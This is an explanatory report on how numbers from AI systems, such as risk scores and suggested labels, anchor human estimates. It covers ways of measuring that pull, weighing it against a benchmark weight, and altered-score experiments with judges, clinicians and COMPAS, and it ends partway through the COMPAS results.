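# Anchoring of human estimates and annotations on numbers supplied by AI systems

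## What anchoring is and how its strength is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of people who see a number before making an estimate to answer closer to that number than the information it provides justifies. Psychologists call the number an anchor and have studied its effect since the early 1970s, mostly with trivia questions, prices and criminal sentences. AI systems now supply such numbers in ordinary work. A judge may see a risk score, which ranks or estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A radiologist may see a computed probability of cancer, and a data annotator may see a suggested label, which is a model's category or rating that the annotator can accept or change.

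Any of these can act as an anchor, but any of them may also be accurate, in which case moving towards it is sensible. In this report, "pull" means how far answers move for each unit of change in the displayed number, whether or not the movement is justified. Anchoring is only the part of the movement that the number's information value does not justify.

### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

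In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). Each participant first watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, and said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number it showed. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

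The anchoring index turns this into a single figure:

anchoring index = (answer under the high anchor − answer under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the two groups gave the same answer, and an index of 1 means that their answers differed by as much as the anchors did. Calculating the index does not require knowing the true percentage.

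The index depends on how far apart the experimenter sets the anchors. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people whether Mahatma Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, or before or after the age of 140. The average guesses were 50 and 67, so the index is 17/131, or 0.13. Nobody can plausibly answer 140, and anchors that far apart lower the index almost by arithmetic. The low index therefore doesn't mean that these anchors had a third of the psychological force of the wheel. In 1995, Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman addressed this problem by first putting their questions to a group who saw no anchor. They then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the low and high anchors for everyone else. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) describes this procedure. Indices from different questions are roughly comparable when experimenters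 choose the anchors this way.

### Weight of advice

The other common measure needs two answers from the same person, one before the number appears and one after:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a dock strike at 30%, sees a model's forecast of 70%, and revises her estimate to 40%. Her weight of advice is (40 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30), or 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way to the model's forecast. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its forecast. The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If she had started at 68% and ended at 71%, her weight would be 1.5, and if she had started at 70%, it would be undefined.

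The anchoring index compares groups who saw different numbers, while weight of advice compares one person's answers before and after seeing a number. The two measures agree under a simple model. Suppose each person has a private estimate *p* and gives weight *w* to the displayed number *a*, so that the final answer is (1 − *w*)*p* + *wa*. Weight of advice then equals *w*. If we randomly assign people to see a high number *H* or a low number *L*, both groups have the same private estimates on average, so these cancel when we subtract one group's mean answer from the other's. The difference is *w*(*H* − *L*), and dividing it by *H* − *L* gives the anchoring index, which is also *w*.

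The two measures give different results when people discount a number more heavily the further it lies from their own view, as they presumably do with an age of 140. The results also differ if writing down a first estimate changes what people do next. I suspect this happens often, because a forecaster who has committed herself to 30% has her own number to defend, and it may anchor her much as an outside number would. When software shows the score as soon as the case opens, there is no earlier answer to compare with, so anchoring can only be measured by comparing groups.

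To judge whether people moved too far, we have to compare either measure with the benchmark weight, which is the weight a well-informed reasoner would give the number, considering both its accuracy and their own. A weight of 0.25 is too high if the model does no better than chance, but too low if the model is far more accurate than the forecaster. The number from a wheel of fortune has a benchmark weight of zero, so the whole 0.36 appears to be anchoring.

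### Why a number seen first moves the answer

Psychologists have never agreed on why anchors work. The rival explanations lead to different predictions about how a number from an AI system will affect people's estimates and what would weaken that effect.

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment: people start from the anchor, adjust in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. They found the same pattern when nobody had supplied an anchor. People had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. Those who saw the sequence starting with 1 gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw it starting with 8 gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted upwards by far too little. However, in an earlier technical report, *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and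 Kahneman (1973) described heuristics of this kind as usually effective.

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described the process as a loop. A person checks whether the current value is plausible, adjusts it if it isn't, and repeats this until a value seems plausible. Because plausible values form a range, the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor. For example, a clinician who finds a risk score of 80% implausibly high might lower it until it seems plausible at 60%, although she would have estimated 45% without the score. If the score had fallen inside her plausible range, she would have had no reason to adjust it. Haste should strengthen anchoring because it leaves less time to adjust.

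*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested that last expectation in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time on anchoring. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure of about twice or half the true length. Estimates under the high anchors were on average about 1,570 km longer than under the low ones, a very large gap, and a two-minute limit did not widen it significantly. This test is limited because people under the time limit finished in about half the time but reported feeling hardly more hurried than the others, so they may have worked faster without cutting their adjustment short.

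An older result is also evidence that adjustment does not fully explain anchoring. In Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, only 15% of the people who saw no anchor gave an estimate below the low anchor. When people who saw that anchor were asked only whether the true value was above or below it, a much larger share said below. The anchor had shifted their view before they made any estimate they could adjust.

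Such results favoured an account based on selective recall, in which comparing the target with the anchor brings to mind evidence that fits the anchor, and the person then estimates from that biased sample. In Chapman and Johnson's example, someone valuing a bus trip thinks of hard seats and diesel fumes after a low anchor, and of a touring coach with reclining seats after a high one. Mussweiler and Strack asked some people whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below 5°C, and others whether it was above or below 20°C. Those who had considered the low figure were then quicker to recognise words such as "snow", and those who had considered the high figure were quicker with words such as "sun".

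Chapman and Johnson found that anchoring shrank when they prompted people to think of ways in which the item differed from the anchor. Prompts to think of similarities had no effect, as one would expect if people think of similarities anyway. Applied to AI risk scores, the account implies that a judge who sees a high score will pay more attention to the prior arrests in a file and less to the steady job. Asking the judge for reasons why the score might be wrong should help much more than saying that the score is worthless, because recalling evidence that fits the score is supposed to be automatic.

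Röseler and colleagues consider this account falsified, citing work by Bahník and by Harris and colleagues. Even if the account is wrong, the remedy of prompting people to look for contrary evidence may well be useful, whatever the reason they overlooked it.

Another possibility is that the anchor distorts how people use the response scale without changing their impression of the case. After someone sees a 90 on a 100-point scale, 50 seems low, so they give a 60 to a case they consider average. If AI scores have this effect, ratings on the AI's scale will shift, but decisions made in other terms (detain or release, treat or wait) will not.

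Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked some Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes, and others whether they would pay $200. The figure moved people's estimates of what the average resident would contribute, but not their estimates of the percentage who would pay $100. If the anchor had changed beliefs about the neighbours' generosity, both answers should have moved. Kahneman and Knetsch interpreted the result as shallow priming, in which the later question brings back a number that resembles the answer it asks for. A finding by Strack and Mussweiler is hard to explain by scale distortion: a figure given as the height of the Brandenburg Gate moved estimates of its height but not of its width, although both are lengths.

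The remaining account is that people may take the number as a hint. Someone who asks whether a used car is worth more or less than $8,000 suggests that the price is near that figure, and a listener can reasonably use that information. An AI system's output is openly a hint, since it is meant to inform the reader. If this account is right, estimates should move further toward the number when people believe the system is accurate and should not move when they believe it is guessing, and much of the movement would not be anchoring. The obvious test is to use numbers that people know are uninformative.

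### Estate agents, judges and dice

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale ran the classic study of anchoring in professionals in 1987. Estate agents and students toured a real house, received a packet of information about it and estimated its appraised value. The researchers varied the listing price in the packet from low to high. Both groups gave higher valuations when the listing price was higher, even though the tour and the packet gave them plenty of other evidence.

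Chapman and Johnson call this result particularly impressive and say that the listing price should be irrelevant to the appraised value. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, find it unsurprising, since owners do not pick listing prices at random and often base them on appraisals. I think Wilson and colleagues have the stronger argument. An agent who ignored the listing price would discard information, and we can't tell from the experiment how much attention the price deserved. The same problem arises when the number comes from a competent AI system.

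Birte Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested the hint explanation with German legal professionals. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews their experiments. In an early one, the sentencing demand came from a first-year computer science student, and it still strongly influenced experienced trial judges. The team then removed the human source by telling participants clearly that the number was random. Judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read a realistic but invented file about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences.

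Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the next experiment participants produced it themselves. Junior lawyers with some courtroom experience threw a pair of dice, loaded to give three or nine, and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. Asked directly, 79% said the demand was not relevant to their decision. Their sentences ranged from one to twelve months, and those who had thrown the high number again gave longer sentences on average.

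This is hard to explain as reasonable use of a hint, but that explanation is not completely ruled out. About a fifth of the lawyers did not call the number irrelevant. The number was also presented as a prosecutor's demand, which deserves attention in a real court, so the lawyers may have given it some weight out of habit. Englich reports that, in the same series, experienced judges moved as far as junior lawyers did and differed only in feeling much more certain of their sentences.

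Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, also gave hypothetical cases to more than six hundred trial judges in three countries and found that misleading reference points affected their decisions. Judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, which looks more like an effect of the response scale than of a suggested number. A meta-analysis of legal studies, summarised by Palo Alto University, found an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without one, with some evidence of publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results). Later experiments have used altered risk scores as the anchor instead of the prosecutor's demand.

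### Which anchoring effects replicate

Other laboratories have replicated basic anchoring, unlike many famous findings in psychology. The Many Labs project, which repeated thirteen well-known effects with about 5,000 people, reproduced anchoring on all four of its estimation questions. The largest pooled estimate comes from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes. The average difference is 0.825 standard deviations, and it stays large after corrections for publication bias.

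A standardised effect divides the gap between groups by the spread of people's answers, while the anchoring index divides it by the distance between the anchors. In Many Labs, the standardised effect was larger than in the original study, although the raw gaps between groups were smaller. A standardised effect of 0.825 therefore doesn't show how many months or percentage points a given anchor would add to an estimate. Results also vary enormously between studies, more than chance would produce, so the average poorly predicts the effect in any particular setting.

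The weak results mostly involve numbers unrelated to the question. "Incidental" anchors are numbers that are in view but that nobody asks the person to consider. Wilson and colleagues reported effects of this kind. Their students drew a slip with the number 1,930 and compared it with the number of doctors in the local phone book, which raised their guesses about how many countries belong to the United Nations. Clayton Critcher and Gilovich reported similar effects in 2008 from numbers merely present in the surroundings. A much larger repeat of one of their studies found no effect, and *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* notes that David Shanks and colleagues reached the same negative conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments. Effects of numbers flashed too briefly to notice consciously have also failed to replicate.

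The evidence on openly random numbers is mixed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* lists them among the conditions with reduced or null effects, along with incidental numbers and anchors from a different dimension. In a 2003 experiment, students with higher final digits in their social security numbers offered more for wine and chocolates. But two later teams rolled dice in front of participants to set the starting price and found no effect on valuations. Their results are hard to reconcile with the study in which dice rolls swayed German lawyers. The tasks differ in several ways, and it isn't clear which difference matters. I think the lawyer study is good evidence that an uninformative number can sway professionals, but not that it usually will.

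Wilson and colleagues found that anchoring was difficult to avoid even for people who knew about it in advance. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that scores for individual susceptibility are unreliable. An experiment can show that a displayed number influences a group of radiologists, but it is much harder to identify which radiologists it influences most.

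An AI system's score is the kind of anchor whose effect replicates well. It concerns the quantity the person has to judge, uses the same scale, and is usually plausible, and the person has been asked to look at it. These are also the conditions under which it makes most sense to treat the number as a hint. The classic experiments therefore give good reason to expect AI scores to pull people's judgments toward them, but little guidance on how much of that effect is anchoring.

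### Anchoring and automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output, or overlooking something the machine missed, because of inadequate checking. It can occur without any number, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it and she never searched that part of the image. Anchoring can affect even someone who checks everything. A clinician may read the entire file, reject a displayed risk of 80%, and settle on 60% when she would otherwise have said 45%. To count cases of automation bias, researchers need the ground truth, the correct answer for each case, so that they can tell when the machine was wrong. They can measure how strongly a number anchors people without it, by comparing the answers people give after seeing two different numbers.

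## What changing only the displayed number can prove

An altered-number test changes only the number attributed to the AI system and keeps the rest of the case the same. Suppose two groups of clinicians read the same patient file, but one group sees an AI risk estimate of 70% and the other sees 30%. If the first group's own estimates average 58% and the second group's average 42%, the difference in the displayed number caused the 16-point gap, apart from chance differences between the groups.

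Assigning the displayed number at random can show whether it influences clinicians' estimates, because the number then doesn't depend on how sick the patient is. Ordinary records can't show this. In a hospital's files, high scores and high clinical estimates would go together even if no clinician ever looked at the scores, because both depend on the patient's condition.

### The test in symbols

Write *x* for the case evidence, and *H* and *L* for the high and low displayed numbers. Then:

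pull = (mean answer given *x* and *H* − mean answer given *x* and *L*) ÷ (*H* − *L*)

For the clinicians, the pull is (58 − 42) ÷ (70 − 30), or 0.4, calculated the same way as the anchoring index. With many cases, each participant can see high numbers on some and low numbers on others, as long as nobody sees the same case twice. For yes-or-no decisions, the share of people who say yes replaces the mean answer.

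The formula needs no ground truth, unlike most research on reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Applying these definitions requires knowing which advice was correct. The altered-number test does not, so it also works for sentencing, essay grading or moral questions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and cites earlier work in which inconsistent AI advice still influenced moral judgments.

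An average pull of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way to the displayed number, or that 40% of people copied it and the rest ignored it. Comparing two displayed numbers also doesn't show what people would have answered without one, so the study needs a third group that sees no number. If clinicians who saw no score averaged 44%, the high score moved the average by 14 points and the low score by 2.

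Changing only the number is also harder than it sounds. If the display turns from amber to red at 60%, or adds a written explanation of the score, the experiment measures the effect of the whole display.

### How much error a gap implies

The gap between the two groups also sets a minimum for their error. Write *T* for the truth, and *y*<sub>H</sub> and *y*<sub>L</sub> for the answers that follow the high and low numbers. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two points is never more than the distance from one to the other by way of a third:

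|*y*<sub>H</sub> − *y*<sub>L</sub>| ≤ |*y*<sub>H</sub> − *T*| + |*y*<sub>L</sub> − *T*|

Dividing both sides by two shows that the mean absolute error of the two answers is at least half the gap between them. For answers of 58% and 42%, that is 8 points. The mean error is exactly 8 points if the truth lies between the two answers, and larger if it lies outside them. If the truth is 20%, for example, the errors are 38 and 22 points, and their mean is 30. The bound also holds for group averages, because a group's answers are, on average, at least as far from the truth as their average is.

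This error arises in an experiment where someone chose two numbers 40 points apart. A working system would normally show only one of them. The bound also applies in practice when the system could have shown either number, for example when two vendors' models disagree by 40 points about the same patient, or when a language model gives different scores on repeated runs. A hospital in that position could learn, without following up any patients, that its clinicians' estimates are off by at least 8 points on average across the two scores.

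The bound also can't show that the number did harm. If clinicians working alone are off by 12 points on average, an error of 8 points with the number displayed is an improvement. Where no correct answer exists, as in sentencing, there is no error to bound, though it is still troubling if the same offence brings a longer sentence because a screen showed a higher number.

### How much weight the number deserves

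The main objection to treating pull as evidence of bias is that people should respond to useful advice. Whether a pull is too strong depends on the benchmark weight.

The mathematics comes from forecasting. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits Reid, and Bates and Granger, with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally, which they developed in the late 1960s. Suppose the person's private estimate is *p* = *T* + *e*<sub>h</sub> and the AI's number is *a* = *T* + *e*<sub>a</sub>. Both are unbiased, which means that their errors average zero. Let *s*<sub>h</sub> and *s*<sub>a</sub> be the standard deviations of the human and AI errors, and let *r* be the correlation between them. If the person gives the AI's number a weight of *w*, her answer is (1 − *w*)*p* + *wa*, and her error is (1 − *w*)*e*<sub>h</sub> + *we*<sub>a</sub>. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The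 forecast combination puzzle*, give the variance of such a combination:

*V*(*w*) = (1 − *w*)²*s*<sub>h</sub>² + *w*²*s*<sub>a</sub>² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r s*<sub>h</sub>*s*<sub>a</sub>

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve, and the best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − *w*)*s*<sub>h</sub>² + 2*w s*<sub>a</sub>² + 2(1 − 2*w*)*r s*<sub>h</sub>*s*<sub>a</sub> = 0

Collecting the terms in *w* gives the benchmark weight:

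*w*\* = (*s*<sub>h</sub>² − *r s*<sub>h</sub>*s*<sub>a</sub>) ÷ (*s*<sub>h</sub>² + *s*<sub>a</sub>² − 2*r s*<sub>h</sub>*s*<sub>a</sub>)

Suppose the clinician's errors have a spread of 15 points, the AI's have a spread of 10, and the two are unrelated. The benchmark weight is then 225 ÷ 325, or 0.69. If the spreads are equal, the weight is 0.5 for any correlation below 1. The weight is 0 for a random number, such as the one from the wheel of fortune, and the formula approaches 0 as *s*<sub>a</sub> grows without limit.

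| Displayed number | Benchmark weight | A pull of 0.5 is |
|---|---|---|
| AI spread 10, human spread 15, unrelated errors | 0.69 | too little |
| AI spread 10, human spread 15, correlation 0.5 | 0.86 | far too little |
| Equal spreads | 0.50 | right |
| Random number | 0 | wholly undue |

The same experimental result can thus mean that people listened too little or that they shouldn't have listened at all.

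A person can be right to give some weight to a number much less accurate than their own estimate. The Economics Network's *Forecast Combination* works through an example with two forecasts whose errors have variances of 2 and 12 and a correlation of −0.6. The worse forecast still gets a weight of 0.25, because the two tend to miss in opposite directions.

A clinician's errors are more likely to correlate positively with an AI's when the model has learned from clinicians' past judgments. Claeskens and colleagues show that the best weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1 once the correlation exceeds the smaller error spread divided by the larger. If the spread is 10 for the AI and 15 for the clinician, that threshold is 0.67, and at a correlation of 0.8 the benchmark weight on the AI's number is 1.24. A weight above 1 means the clinician should move past the AI's number. Her errors are mostly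 larger versions of the AI's, so if her estimate is above the AI's, both are probably too high.

An experimenter can measure the pull without ground truth, but can estimate *s*<sub>h</sub>, *s*<sub>a</sub> and *r* only from cases whose outcomes are known, and no such cases exist for criminal sentences.

Estimated benchmarks also call for some caution. In the first row of the table, the ideal weight gives an error variance of 69 (a standard deviation of 8.3 points), while averaging the two forecasts equally gives 81 (a standard deviation of 9.0). Claeskens and colleagues show that if the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, its uncertainty adds the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the forecasts. If the weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the difference has a variance of 325, this adds 0.04 × 325, or 13. The total is then 82, slightly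 worse than the equal average.

Simple averages often beat theoretically optimal weights, a result forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes such weights as performing poorly on new data, and proposes a correction that makes them competitive. So a clinician whose pull is 0.5 when the calculated benchmark is 0.69 hasn't clearly made a mistake. Experimenters would do better to report a range for the benchmark and call a pull undue only when it falls well above that range.

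The calculation is different when people must choose one of two answers rather than a value in between, as with many suggested labels. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines appropriate reliance as how often a rational decision-maker would take the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's. If nothing about a case indicates which of them is right, that decision-maker always sides with the one that is more often right when they disagree, however small its advantage. The same small advantage for the AI can therefore justify following it in every disagreement over labels, but giving its numbers a weight only slightly above a half.

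### Additions that can reveal undue influence

An experimenter who can't calculate the benchmark weight can sometimes make it zero, most obviously by using a number that participants know is random. *Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment, cites Chapman and Johnson's argument that such numbers provide the strongest proof of anchoring, because people have no rational reason to follow them. The experiment instead gave app users hints containing relevant facts, to keep them engaged, so it could show only that the facts had too much influence.

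An experimenter could apply this test to an AI display by telling participants that the figure in the score field is a random placeholder. If they understand and believe this, any remaining pull is undue. The test doesn't measure how much of a genuine score's pull is undue, since people may treat a placeholder and a genuine score differently. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman generally found the predicted anchoring effect in class when he gave students slips stating that a computer had chosen their number at random. This is second-hand evidence from a teaching exercise, but the slip's wording is a useful model for the statement to participants.

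The benchmark also approaches zero when people can observe the answer themselves, since their own error is then small. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* reports that anchoring persisted in virtual reality even though participants had direct access to the information they needed for the estimate. Direct access doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, so a little of that anchoring could still be reasonable.

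Other additions work even when the benchmark is unknown. One is to vary the order of the information. Half the clinicians read the file and then see the score, and the other half see the score first. Both groups end up with the same evidence. A rational reasoner would reach the same conclusion in either order, because combining evidence by the rules of probability amounts to multiplication, which gives the same result in any order.

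Suppose the pull is 0.6 when the score comes first and 0.4 when it comes last. Applying the triangle inequality to the pulls themselves now shows that they differ from the benchmark weight by at least 0.1 on average, whatever that weight is. It doesn't show whether the pull is too strong when the score comes first or too weak when it comes last.

The argument assumes that people take in the same information whichever number they see. A clinician who sees a reassuring score first may skim the file, which makes her own estimate less accurate and may justify relying more on the score. Her mistake is then skimming the file, which is closer to automation bias than to anchoring.

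An experimenter can also change only the units, displaying a predicted hospital stay as "14 days" or "2 weeks" and asking for the answer in days both times. If answers are closer to 14 when people see "14 days", they are probably carrying the numeral over to their answer instead of using what it means. This assumes that the two versions convey the same thing, but a reader might reasonably take "2 weeks" as less exact because it sounds rounded. Changing the units of the answer instead can reveal effects of the response scale, such as the shorter sentences given by judges who had to state them in months.

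The experimenter can also set the benchmark by telling participants how accurate the system is. The experimenter has to state the size of the errors, such as "this model's predictions typically miss by 10 points", because a percentage of correct answers doesn't determine how much weight a numerical estimate should get. Even for simpler choices, researchers have disputed how far people should follow advice described as 85% accurate. The benchmark also depends on how accurate participants are on their own and how much their errors overlap with the model's, and many participants won't know either. If they overrate their own accuracy, they will give the model too little weight even if they understand everything they were told about it.

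Researchers can also make the displayed number increasingly implausible. The benchmark formula gives the AI's number the same weight however far it is from the reader's own estimate, because it assumes that the AI's error spread is known for certain. A reader should also consider that the system may have failed. Suppose it works 95% of the time, with a spread of 10 points, and otherwise displays an arbitrary number between 0 and 100. A clinician whose own estimate is 30%, with a spread of 15 points, sees a score of 40%. The score fits her view, so the system is probably working, and the benchmark weight is 0.67. If the score is 90%, a malfunction becomes the more likely explanation and the weight falls to about 0.10. She should then move about 6 points towards 90%, slightly less than she should move towards 40%.

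A pull that stays at 0.67 as the number moves from 40% to 90% would therefore suggest that she isn't checking the number against the case. The test assumes that participants know enough to recognise an implausible number and have no reason to think the system has information they lack. A radiologist might reasonably take a surprising score as a sign that she missed something.

The evidence on how strongly extreme anchors affect people is mixed. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) cites work by Pohl in which anchoring was absent when people considered the anchor implausible, and a later study in which it was weaker but still present. In *Fooling with facts*, extreme anchors made answers more varied but did not reduce the average response. That could happen if some people dismissed an extreme number while others fully adopted it, so experimenters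 should report the spread of answers as well as the mean.

The remaining addition compares how strongly informative and irrelevant numbers pull estimates. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses this design on language models, and it would work equally well on people. The study sets anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts describe the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and others describe the same number as coming from a reliable reference source. Jhang calculates an anchoring index on a logarithmic scale for each description, then subtracts the index for the random-number generator from the index for the reference source. The difference, called source selectivity, measures how much the response depends on the number's stated source.

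If people had a pull of 0.6 from a "reliable" number and 0.2 from a "random" one, their selectivity would be 0.4. We could attribute 0.2 of the reliable number's pull to anchoring and 0.4 to sensible use of advice only if a bare number pulls just as strongly when people are also weighing advice, and we need not assume that it does. The 0.4 could also be more or less weight than the advice deserves. Jhang makes the related point that the informative anchors are wrong by design, so the measure reflects sensitivity to the source's description, not accuracy. A selectivity of zero is easier to interpret, because people who respond equally to a random number and a reliable one must be giving at least one of them the wrong weight.

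### When participants don't know about the alteration

In most altered-number experiments, participants believe that the AI system produced a number the experimenter actually chose. There are therefore two possible benchmarks for how much weight they should give it. If the experimenter picked 70% or 30% by coin toss, the number contains no information about the patient, so the benchmark based on its actual information value is zero. But the participant was told that an accurate system produced the number, and based on what she was told, a weight of 0.69 may be right. Calling her entire response anchoring would treat her trust in the experimenter as a bias.

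Lieder makes this argument about anchoring experiments in general, since people can reasonably take a number in a question as a hint. Lieder applies a weaker version even to the wheel of fortune, because the experimenter would hardly ask whether the African share was above or below the wheel's number if the answer were obvious. On this view, being asked the question is some evidence that the number is plausible, however it was produced.

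The argument seems weak for the wheel, because participants could see that the experimenter would have asked about whatever number came up. It is much stronger for an AI score, which the experimenter openly presents as information about the case. It therefore applies much more to experiments that altered scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, than to the experiments with dice.

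Even though these experiments deceive participants, they still measure how much of the AI's error reaches the human decision. If a real system overstates a patient's risk by 20 points and the pull is 0.4, the clinician's estimate will be about 8 points too high. A hospital needs to know this even if every clinician is behaving sensibly. With a benchmark weight of 0.69, a perfectly rational clinician would pass on more of the error, about 14 points, and would still be more accurate over many patients than if she ignored the system. Such findings are therefore evidence that the system's errors affect decisions, but showing that its users are biased requires something further.

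Telling participants that some numbers are false removes the deception but changes what the experiment measures, because people will reasonably trust every number less. Experimenters could instead find two models that disagree about the same case and show each group one model's genuine score. But cases on which good models disagree widely are probably unusual, so the anchoring effect in those cases may not be typical.

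A cleaner solution requires knowing the true value. The experimenter displays that value plus a random error with a spread of 10 points, and tells participants so. The benchmark is then easy to calculate, because *s*<sub>a</sub> is 10, the correlation is zero by design, and participants' own accuracy can be estimated from their unaided answers.

### Stopping early to save time

The benchmark weight doesn't account for the time it takes to think. Resource-rational accounts do, and treat anchoring as a reasonable trade between accuracy and time. In Lieder's model, a person starts from the anchor and repeatedly makes small random changes to the estimate. She keeps any change that makes the estimate more plausible, and sometimes keeps one that makes it less plausible. Each step removes about the same fraction of the remaining bias, so later steps reduce the bias less but take just as long. She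 should stop when the next step would improve the estimate too little to justify the time.

As a simplified example, suppose a clinician starts from a displayed risk of 70% and would settle on 30% if she thought for long enough. Each step of thinking closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the first improves her estimate by 8 points, the second by 6.4 points, and so on. If she takes another step only when it improves her estimate by at least 2 points, she stops after seven steps, at about 38%. If she is busier and requires at least 4 points, she stops after four, at about 46%. Both estimates stay above 30% without her having to believe that the score is accurate.

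After *t* steps that each leave a fraction *q* of the gap, her average estimate is *q*<sup>*t*</sup> times the anchor plus (1 − *q*<sup>*t*</sup>) times the value she would have settled on. This has the same form as the advice formula, with *q*<sup>*t*</sup> in place of the weight *w*. The size of the pull therefore can't show whether someone gave the number a weight of 0.4 or gave it no credence and stopped adjusting with 40% of the gap left. Measuring how the pull varies with knowledge doesn't distinguish the two either, because Lieder's model implies that people who know less will stay closer to the anchor, and the benchmark formula also gives more weight to the AI when the human's errors are larger.

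Changing the penalty for time or errors should help, because the benchmark weight depends on neither. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, asked online participants to predict when a bus would leave. In their second experiment, participants first said whether it would leave before or after a given time, which was 3 minutes past the scheduled departure of either the first or the second bus. Depending on the round, they lost points for every second they took, for inaccuracy, for both, or for neither.

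Predictions averaged 12.1 minutes of delay after the late anchor and 10.0 minutes after the early one. By the study's measure, participants adjusted 44% of the way to the correct answer when only errors were penalized, but only 25% when only time was penalized. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the sample was small, with 43 of the 60 people recruited remaining after exclusions.

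Lieder and colleagues estimated adjustment from how closely predictions followed the actual departure times. Those times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would vary less than the outcomes and would seem to show too little adjustment. Hurried or careless answers would also follow the outcomes less closely, with or without an anchor. The anchor's direct effect was modest. In the example the study quotes, the buses are 20 minutes apart, so a 2-minute difference in predictions is an anchoring index of only about 0.1.

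Lieder's model also fits some older data well. It gives an average anchoring index of 53% for Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, close to the observed 48%. It fits an experiment with financial incentives less well, predicting a 42% reduction in anchoring when the observed reduction was 8%. The estimated number of steps also varies greatly between experiments, which Lieder attributes partly to a trade-off between the number of steps and their size. Röseler and colleagues report no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor, which is compatible with Lieder's model because its steps can go either way. Their finding that time limits had no effect on anchoring is harder to reconcile with the model, unless the people under time limits worked faster.

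*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) applies the resource-rational account to AI-assisted decisions by varying how much time people have to move away from the AI's answer, which it calls "de-anchoring". More time should help if people stay close to a wrong answer because they stopped adjusting too soon. If they stay close because they trust the system, more time may change little, and better information about the system's accuracy would be more useful. Moving away from the AI's answer improves a decision only when the person was giving that answer too much weight.

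Whether stopping early is reasonable also depends on whose interests count. A judge with forty bail hearings in a day may gain more by saving ten minutes on each than she loses through slightly worse estimates, but the defendant bears most of the harm from an error and gets none of the saved time. A pull above the benchmark weight can therefore be sensible for the judge and still unduly influence the defendant's case. The court could reduce the pull by scheduling fewer hearings, even without training the judge about bias.

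## Experiments that alter the AI's number in court and clinical cases

### COMPAS scores moved by three points

In 2019, Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo published two experiments on how COMPAS scores affect people's predictions about defendants. The first used the true scores, and its results alone would have suggested that the scores had little effect, but the second experiment altered them.

The first experiment had 225 participants in three groups of 75, all American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone read the same 40 profiles of real people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Each was a short paragraph giving the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. Participants rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether he or she would commit another crime within two years. They earned $1, plus a $2 bonus if more than 65% of their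 predictions were right.

One group saw only the profiles, and a second also saw each defendant's COMPAS score. A third group saw the score and a warning that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The warning was modelled on language that the Wisconsin Supreme Court recommended in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

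Participants predicted correctly 54.2% of the time without the COMPAS score, 51.0% with it, and 53.5% with the score and the warning. Neither the score nor the warning made a statistically significant difference. COMPAS itself was right 65.0% of the time.

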